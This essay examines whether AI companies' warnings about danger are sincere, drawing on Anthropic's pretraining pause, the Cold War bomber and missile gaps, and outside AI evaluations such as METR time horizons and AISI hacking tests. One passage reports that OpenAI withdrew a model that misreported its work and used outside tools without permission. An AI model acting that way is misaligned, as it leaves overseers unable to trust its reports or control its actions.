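An action that accompanies a warning is better evidence than talk if a company that didn't believe the warning would lose a lot by taking it. Economists call this a costly signal. If the company would have done the same thing for ordinary business reasons, the action doesn't help show whether the warning is sincere. A costly signal is also evidence of sincerity rather than of danger. A company that proved its sincerity would at best be as credible as the neutral source in the worked example, whose warning still leaves the chance at 50%.

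On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the chief executive's explanation. Amodei said he wanted time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend), and called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In July, 1,386 employees of these companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that every company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

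Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, eleven days after a flotation that raised $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A Korean market report, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), put the gain at $190 billion. But the report also mentions bargain hunting, since the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, and other technology shares rose too. Anthropic's sincerity is in any case better judged by how it expected investors to react when it made the decision. It may well have expected a fall, because Jackson had noticed in September that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

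A purely commercial company might have done the same. A LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside would expose a fake this public. That is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders can't see the training schedule. Better security also has a business purpose, because it stops rivals from stealing the model.

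Anthropic could also benefit from the goodwill. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that days before the flotation, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If responsible practices attract recruits, as Amodei says they do, the company also recovers some of its money.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how long the pause postpones dangerous capabilities. The group's model gives a median of two to three days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. That is about one day of delay for every two or three weeks of pause, because research continues in the meantime.

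This estimate covers only the benefit to the world, and a company can sacrifice a lot without achieving anything. But if research continues, Anthropic probably gives up little of its technical lead. Its main sacrifice is likely to be selling its next model later.

Moving staff is harder to explain commercially, because people working on safety and security can't build the next model at the same time. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and that some launches slipped as a result.

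Together, these steps are moderately good evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings, though the six-week delay is the weakest of them. Outsiders mostly have only the company's word for the details, and it is easy to claim a sacrifice until somebody can check it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points", but a company naturally remembers the sacrifices it made better than the ones it didn't make. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, that it sometimes doesn't, and that events sometimes leave it no choice. What Anthropic does in January will be more informative, particularly if it extends the delay while a rival releases something better.

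In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The news came out the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

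OpenAI's loss was real but limited. It said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it kept the most basic part of the work. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

OpenAI could easily have cancelled the model for ordinary business reasons, since an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a defective product. The cancellation is therefore little evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders believe AI could cause a catastrophe. It is much better evidence that this model was deceptive and overstepped its instructions, because OpenAI had a strong reason to find that its best model had passed, yet admitted that it had failed. Jackson expected people to call the announcement a stunt to excite investors, but withholding the model sends customers to OpenAI's main competitor, which makes that explanation less plausible.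 Unfortunately, it also keeps the public from testing the model.

Neither company has stopped building altogether, but that is weak evidence about whether its warnings are sincere. Another LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, imagines a developer that sees an 80% chance of things going well if it builds quickly, and only 60% if somebody else does. That developer would be sincerely frightened and still keep building. A developer that cared only about money would also keep building, and might well give the same explanation.

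### When a small chance is enough

To decide whether to act, the council, company or government needs more than the probability of the danger. A remedy is worth buying if

p × L × e > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss it would cause, e is the share of that expected loss the remedy would remove, and C is what the remedy costs. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $2 trillion, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth up to $2 billion, even though the disaster will probably never happen.

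A danger can justify action even if an interested party's warning gets little weight. Before the warning, the chance of the loss was 10%, so a complete remedy was worth buying if it cost less than 10% of the loss. The warning raises the chance to 12%, so the warning alone should change the decision only for remedies that cost between 10% and 12% of the loss. The independent test would move the chance to either 35% or 3%, which could change many more decisions, so paying for it may be more useful than hearing the warning again.

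Any of the three numbers on the left can be exaggerated. Someone who doubles each of them in the example claims a 2% chance of a $4 trillion loss and a measure that removes a fifth of the risk. None of these looks outrageous beside the honest figure, but together they make the measure seem worth $16 billion, eight times the honest estimate.

Public arguments about AI mostly concern p, and e gets less attention than it deserves. In September, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. In November, he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The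 14-day wait Anthropic is trying would delay it by 37 days. During the wait, research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These modelled figures are uncertain, and Amodei calls the 14 days "a small first step". Still, four months is well short of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the industry to someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Häggström and Lifland both think the proposed remedies would do too little about the danger, and neither thinks the danger is exaggerated.

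The effect of a remedy, e, can also be negative. This happens if buying more chips for safety research speeds up the arrival of dangerous models enough to outweigh the safety gained, and the purchase then does more harm when the danger is greater. The value of e matters most when L is the death of everyone, because almost any probability then makes the expected loss enormous. A plan to build a huge data centre and a plan to ban it will both seem worth the money if their supporters can choose e.

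## How did the bomber and missile gaps arise, and what exposed them?

In the 1950s, American intelligence twice forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have several times as many long-range weapons as it went on to build, first bombers and then missiles. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, the agency has released 189 documents on the missile dispute for the first time, so outsiders can now compare each agency's estimates with what the Soviets had.

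### Counting bombers

In July 1955, American air attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet jet bomber, flying past in three groups. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's collection of CIA records and histories, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, that Air Force intelligence assumed the Soviets had shown about half their fleet and so had already built about 56. The CIA's official history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* concludes that the Soviets apparently flew the same ten aircraft past more than once, and that these were probably all the Bisons they had. Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this.

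The analysts also knew the size of the Moscow factory from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it worked two shifts, that its output would rise with practice as it had in American factories, and that the Soviets would build a second factory. They calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to hit all the American targets they supposedly wanted to destroy. Kaplan says the analysts accepted whatever evidence seemed to confirm this aim, even when other evidence suggested otherwise.

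In March 1956, a National Intelligence Estimate forecast that the Soviets would have 400 Bison bombers and 300 Bear turboprops by mid-1959. By the same estimate, they then had about 75 of the two types combined. The agencies acknowledged that they lacked the intelligence to forecast the fleet's size with confidence, but the next estimate raised the forecast to 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. The Army's intelligence chief dissented in a footnote. He pointed out that the factory was making two or three Bisons a month and would have to make more than ten a month to reach 500 in time. At the current rate, as anyone with access to the estimate could have calculated, there would be about 180.

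The CIA had no charter to analyse military forces, but its economists studied Soviet military spending and knew how to read factory markings. The attachés had photographed Bison bombers near the Moscow factory, and the tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The Air Force estimate depended on the factory building planes in batches of ten. If it did, each photographed plane had an even chance of carrying a number from the upper half of its batch. The chance that, say, eight different planes would all come from the lower half is one in 256. The economists concluded that the factory built planes in batches of five, which halved the estimated output.

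The Air Force replied that the sample was too small and that batches of ten fitted everything else it knew about the factory and Soviet aims. But much of what it thought it knew was assumptions that would also be wrong if the batches were of five.

From 1956 the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, photographed the Soviet Union. Garthoff credits the CIA's analysis of aircraft factories, which used these photographs, with lowering the bomber forecasts by 1958. The agencies had projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviets never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers to refuel other aircraft.

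Kaplan gives Sputnik more of the credit. He says the Air Force and the CIA were deadlocked until October 1957, when the satellite's launch suggested that Moscow had chosen missiles over bombers. The two explanations are compatible. The CIA's work gave the agencies a good reason to drop the bomber figure, and Sputnik let the Air Force drop it while still believing that the Soviets wanted a huge force to attack the United States.

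### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, a few weeks before Sputnik. By the end of the year, American intelligence was forecasting up to 500 Soviet ICBMs. No solid evidence supported the number, and Kaplan says Air Force intelligence essentially took the old forecast of 500 bombers and changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs".

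The forecasts for mid-1961 then fell as that date approached:

| Date of estimate | CIA or joint figure | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first row counts missiles, while the others count launchers ready to fire them, so part of the fall after 1957 reflects a stricter measure. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the actual number comes from Garthoff.

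Accounts of the missile gap differ slightly on dates. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a file containing a 1968 paper by the analyst Howard Stoertz, says the December 1957 estimate allowed for 500 Soviet missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Garthoff gives only the later date. Kaplan describes a different estimate, from November 1957, which forecast 500 by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if the Soviets rushed. He also dates the Army and Navy's figure of 50 to February 1960, but that month's estimate, the State Department Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, puts both services at about 140. The figure of 50 comes from the August estimate. These differences matter little because all the forecasts were far above the four missiles the Soviets actually had.

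### Why finding nothing changed so little

In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the national estimates, dictated a note to help the CIA's director brief Congress. Kent was confident about how well the Soviet missile worked, because American radar and other instruments had followed its tests. But the evidence about how many missiles the Soviets had built and deployed was "fragmentary and equivocal", and he would have preferred to give no numbers. He
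 said the missile was the one threat the United States could not counter, so "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers". The note survives in the CIA file as an unpublished draft.

The importance of the danger didn't make the number more accurate. A more honest estimate would have given a range as wide as the evidence justified, perhaps from almost none to 200.

Without evidence on deployment, the estimators tried to work out what Moscow would want. In the February 1960 estimate, they wrote that their key judgement rested partly on calculations of how many missiles the Soviets would need for various purposes, such as destroying American bomber bases. The bomber analysts had reasoned the same way. Planners can use this method to work out how many missiles would be dangerous, but it reveals the size of the Soviet force only if the Soviets have the aims and resources that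 the analyst assumes.

The small number of Soviet tests should have raised doubts earlier. By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had fired only six ICBMs and then paused. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, reasoned that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so the figures of six tests and 500 missiles could not both be right. Lanphier, whose company stood to win American contracts if the Soviet programme was large, concluded that the CIA was hiding Soviet tests. An Air Force colonel, Earl McFarland, investigated for the CIA's director and found no sign of hidden tests. One explanation was that Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

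The CIA was slow to accept that the forecast was wrong. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959. When it met that August, there had been 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, but still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. Garthoff says that the Air Force took the long pause in testing to mean that the Soviets had solved their problems and were already deploying the missile. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly suspected unsolved problems. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful but enormous, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Moscow had decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better one.

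In the spring of 1960, an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only one, the test range, and listed four others as possible. Yet CIA analysts, working from American experience, thought a large programme might need up to 500,000 construction workers.

How much this should have lowered the estimate depends on how good the search was. The joint estimate of June 1961 implied that the Soviets had 10 to 15 launching complexes. If there were ten and the search had a 1 in 20 chance of finding each, it would miss all ten about 60% of the time, so finding nothing would prove little. If it had an even chance of finding each, it would miss all ten only about once in a thousand times. Before the satellites, much of the country had never been photographed, and nobody knew which case was closer to the truth.

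The agencies disagreed on this question in the June estimate, now public as the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). In the joint text, they said they could not be sure whether the lack of evidence meant poor coverage or a small programme. The Army and Navy argued that a missile of this size, which had to travel by rail, would have left traces if the Soviets had deployed many.

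The Air Force argued that Soviet secrecy showed how important the missiles were to Moscow. It was studying about 20 further suspicious areas, and said that if some of these turned out to be innocent, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". No failed search could count against this view, which is close to the circular reasoning that Kaufmann lists among the signs of inflation. The intelligence staff of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber and missile force, went further and claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

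The State Department made a better argument for considering the worst case. Its intelligence chief thought there were probably 75 to 125 launchers but wanted the estimate to add that there might be 200, because policymakers needed to know what they could not rule out. His figures were still far too high, but he gave them separately and said the larger one was much less likely, so a reader could tell the forecast from the precaution. Garthoff thinks that worst-case assumptions and the lack of information were the main causes of the whole exaggeration.

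### Which services gained from which numbers

A large Soviet missile force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles, most of which would belong to the Air Force. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they gained if the Soviet force was small. From August 1960, the dissents in the intelligence estimates follow these interests closely. In an internal history reprinted by Bird and Bird, CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter wrote that the August estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes that supported the services' short-term interests.

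The Air Force's longer forecasts look particularly suspicious. Its forecast for mid-1964 was 880 launchers in February 1960, 950 in December 1960 and 850 in June 1961. Meanwhile, its estimate for mid-1961 had fallen from 185 to 120, and the search had found almost nothing. One would expect a forecast that starts lower to end lower, unless the forecaster already has the final number in mind. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965.

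Other evidence points to honest error. Neither the State Department nor the CIA was competing for missiles, yet the State Department's estimates were nearly as high as the Air Force's, and the CIA's August 1960 figure of 150 was nearly 40 times too high. The Army and Navy had reason to go lower, but even their figure of 50 was more than ten times too high. McFarland, who found nothing to support the rumour of hidden tests, was an Air Force officer, and he later pressed his own service to hand over its list of suspected launch sites. Garthoff adds that in the same decade the agencies underestimated Soviet medium bombers and the size of the Soviet army, so they did not always err on the side of alarm.

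The mistake the services shared, then, was mostly honest, and came from poor evidence and a common belief about what Moscow wanted. Self-interest better explains how far each service's estimates differed from the others'. The record rarely shows what individual officers believed, and many may have been sincere.

The services with an interest in a low number were closer to the truth about missiles, but they were not always right. In February 1960 the Army predicted that the Soviets would have only 75 heavy bombers by mid-1963, while the Air Force predicted 200 and the joint estimate was 130. The Army's figure was too low, since the Soviets kept about 100 Bear bombers alone in service throughout the Cold War. According to Kaplan, the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb, so other agencies had some reason to ignore the Navy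 when it was nearly right.

An outsider who knew about these interests might have discounted both sides and split the difference. In August 1960 the Army and Navy's estimate was 50 and the Air Force's was 200. The midpoint, 125, was no help, because discounting for bias works only if at least one estimate is based on good evidence.

### How secret estimates shaped a public argument

The intelligence agencies did not publish their estimates, but parts of them reached the public through leaks and testimony, usually without the doubts and footnotes. Stoertz writes in a paper in the CIA file that the government's defenders and critics both used the estimates' general conclusions in public, and sometimes specific ones.

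Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Air Force secretary who hoped to become president, heard Lanphier's story of the hidden tests and took it to the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and then to President Eisenhower. Eisenhower did not believe it. He had asked an aide what had become of the bomber gap, and had learned that many of its assumptions had proved false. He also knew about the U-2 flights, but they were so secret that he couldn't mention them to Symington, so the public debate about the missile gap went on without the best evidence against it.

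Better estimates made people more suspicious. In 1959 the defence secretary had told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor said there was no gap, because intelligence estimates were now based on what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the yardstick had changed. Dulles explained that the CIA simply had more evidence, but the senators were sceptical, and outsiders could not easily tell an honest correction from a convenient one.

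Experts outside government were not much better informed. RAND, the research institute that advised the Air Force, stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958 and had to rely on the Air Force's own figures. Its analysts tried to be careful by testing their conclusions against a Soviet attack with only 150 or 250 missiles, but Kaplan points out that they couldn't have known that some agencies expected 50. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst, argued in an influential 1959 article that a surprise attack could destroy America's ability to strike back. He said his argument didn't depend on who had more missiles, but it assumed the Soviets would soon have many.

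The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also inflated the threat, because he gained if Americans thought him stronger than he was. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. The joint estimate was still much too high in November 1960, when John F. Kennedy, one of the senators who had backed the Air Force's case, won the presidency.

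By then the United States had already responded to the alarm. According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led it to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. They think the real missile gap was in America's favour by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, reports that the head of Strategic Air Command pressed for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times the number the country eventually built. Not all of this was waste, since some of the new missiles were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers on a runway. But the Soviets then set out to match the American missiles, and in the 1960s American estimators made the opposite mistake, underestimating how much Moscow would sacrifice to do so.

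### Photographs from orbit

U-2 flights could not settle whether there was a missile gap. They photographed the test ranges well but missed most of the areas where the Soviets might have deployed missiles. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet complaints. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected launch sites, and the flights over their territory ended.

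Corona, a secret satellite that sent its film back to Earth in a capsule, first succeeded that August, on its fourteenth attempt. That mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp, but coverage mattered more than sharpness, because proving that there were hardly any launch sites required photographs of nearly everywhere they could be.

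The CIA also had a spy, Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence. In the spring of 1961 he told his American and British contacts that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed. A colonel could be mistaken or part of a deception, so his reports alone did not change the estimate, and the June figure was still 50 to 100. But the reports made analysts take the idea of a small force more seriously.

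That summer, satellite photographs identified new launching complexes, some still under construction, and showed that many of the suspected sites were not launch sites. According to the September estimate, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies now had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. If the Soviets had finished 10 to 15 complexes, five or more should have been visible. The analysts had five confirmed or possible complexes in all, and thought that only a few were ready to fire. They put the force at 10 to 25 launchers, with the upper figure allowing for a few complexes they might have missed.

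The Air Force still dissented, but its estimate of about 50 was now much closer to the joint figure because it had to fit the same photographs. The CIA also had an interest in the outcome. It ran the Corona programme, and Kaplan says its analysts were eager to break into military estimates, which the services had largely kept to themselves. But the photographs showed the same number of launch pads whoever wanted the money, and analysts from a rival service could recount them.

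The photographs also confirmed a real danger. The agencies had estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them able to hit Western Europe. The new evidence barely changed that figure, and it showed that the Soviets wanted more of these missiles than the agencies had thought.

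## Can outside measurement check claims about AI danger?

Satellite photographs settled the missile gap dispute because analysts from rival services could recount the launch pads. The nearest equivalent for AI is a test of the model run by someone other than its developer. Four organisations do much of this testing.

| Organisation | What it mainly measures | Who pays | How it gets models |
|---|---|---|---|
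| METR, a Californian non-profit | How long a task AI can complete, and how much AI speeds up AI research | Donors | Uses public models and asks companies for unreleased ones |
| AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK government | Hacking, biological and chemical abilities, and how well safeguards hold | British taxpayers | Agreements with companies |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department | Similar abilities, and how Chinese models compare with American ones | American taxpayers | Agreements with companies, and downloads of open models |
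| Epoch AI, a research non-profit | Trends across many published tests | Donors and clients, who have included OpenAI | Mostly public models |

None of the four sells AI models, but each has some stake in the results. METR and AISI would matter less, and might find it harder to raise money, if AI turned out to be harmless. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American exports.

Testing a model is different from asking experts what they think. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The study describes its figures as summaries of belief. If the experts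 formed those beliefs from company announcements, surveying them doesn't check the announcements.

### GPT-2, a warning without a test

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs, and declined to release the full version. It feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong.

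Most outsiders could read samples but couldn't try the full model. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and let a few research groups study them. In August, two recent graduates published their own copy, built with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The harms OpenAI feared came later, from much better models. In May 2024 it reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them. Machine-written spam is now common. So OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse to expect, but GPT-2 was not good enough to cause much of it.

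OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is one of the few past cases that can help estimate how often AI companies raise false alarms. It also bears on Anthropic's record, since two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, worked at OpenAI at the time. But OpenAI had said it was unsure, and waiting nine months for the full model did the public little harm. The warning was closer to a precaution than a forecast, though many headlines presented it as a forecast.

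### Can Mythos break into a network?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

A company that calls its own product too dangerous to release invites suspicion. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, a post for the consultancy Airbus Protect, complained of "the usual industry fanfare" and urged security teams to look past the marketing. (The consultancy sells security services, so it isn't neutral either.)

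AISI had early access to Mythos. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute had been running the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, and Mythos succeeded 73% of the time.

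The second kind simulates an attack on a whole network. One simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos failed to finish another simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

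These networks had no defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also told it to attack and given it a way in. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, thought the tests supported Anthropic's claims about finding security flaws. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, thought it was still unclear whether Mythos was a fundamental threat to cybersecurity. Both can be right, since a model can be exceptionally good at finding flaws and still fail against a bank with a competent security team.

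With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to luck because no model had finished that simulation before.

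The tests are also relevant to the demand for compute. Willison cites Drew Breunig's observation that Mythos did better the more money AISI spent on running it. Results were still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If this is generally true, defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. That is an argument for giving defenders more computing power, and it rests on data from a body that doesn't sell any. But AISI measured attacks on undefended networks, so its results don't show how much computing power a defender needs.

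Software maintainers have provided another kind of evidence, which outsiders can check because anyone can inspect a confirmed flaw in public code. Firefox's makers fixed an unusual number of bugs with Mythos. But Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, reported in May that Mythos had listed five vulnerabilities in curl as confirmed, and his team accepted only one, a minor one. He concluded that the hype about Mythos was mainly marketing. However, other AI tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find.

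Overall, the tests supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, but they did not establish how dangerous it was to well-run organisations. OpenAI's agents later got into Australian government medical data, which shows that AI could get into at least some important real systems in 2026.

### A trial with 153 novices

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps that most people would need to carry out large biological attacks. By the summer of 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

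Much of the evidence came from written tests, on which AI did very well. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped novices do work in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The novices attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

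In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.6.

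The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into virus makers, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. So few people finished in either group that even a doubled completion rate would have had only about a one in four chance of being statistically significant. The trial also included no trained biologists, who might get more out of a model because they can already do the manual work.

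So the result weakened the strongest version of the claim for the models of that time, but left open whether it holds for current models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. By November 2026, the figure for the best public models had risen to 27 hours, on a newer set of tasks. Models' ability to help in a laboratory may not have improved as fast, since they can't supply the manual skill a beginner lacks. Somebody would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out.

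### How long a task can AI finish?

Claims about how fast AI is progressing matter for compute because they suggest how soon the other dangers will arrive. The best-known measurement of this progress is METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have repeatedly reposted the time horizon chart, often to suggest that AI will soon replace much office work.

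As explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has each AI model attempt every task six times. Finally it fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time humans needed. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If k were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A long time horizon therefore doesn't mean that anyone can leave the model alone with important work for that long.

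In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026) generously rounded this up to about a full working week in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

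METR publishes much of its data, so outsiders can recheck the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which the human failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. For example, if METR overstated every human time by a factor of two, it would report horizons of 10 and 20 hours instead of 5 and 10, but the horizon would still have doubled once. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank as tasks got longer, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data to test one such possibility.

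In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found a flaw of that general kind among the shorter tasks. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The flaw affects how to read the early part of the chart more than the recent part.

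METR's estimates for individual models have been very uncertain. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had by then joined METR, decided that her guess was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the 95% range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks that the model failed. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

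The biggest doubt is whether performance on tidy tasks predicts performance in ordinary work. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs and that the professionals it timed had little background on each project, so they took longer than an experienced employee would. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs for their own staff. At 80% reliability, Naam's projection for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes and Google's about 9.

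This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI ability, and used the best model available anywhere rather than each company's own. Matching the models reduces the ratios from 133 and 177 to 33 and 41. Employees may also give AI some tasks that nobody could complete. Still, a thirtyfold gap is too big to ignore, and METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, though their ratings had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Epoch AI also found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

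METR's measurements therefore support the claim that AI is improving very fast at software tasks with checkable answers, but they don't show how fast it is improving at work that takes judgement.

### Did progress become seven times faster?

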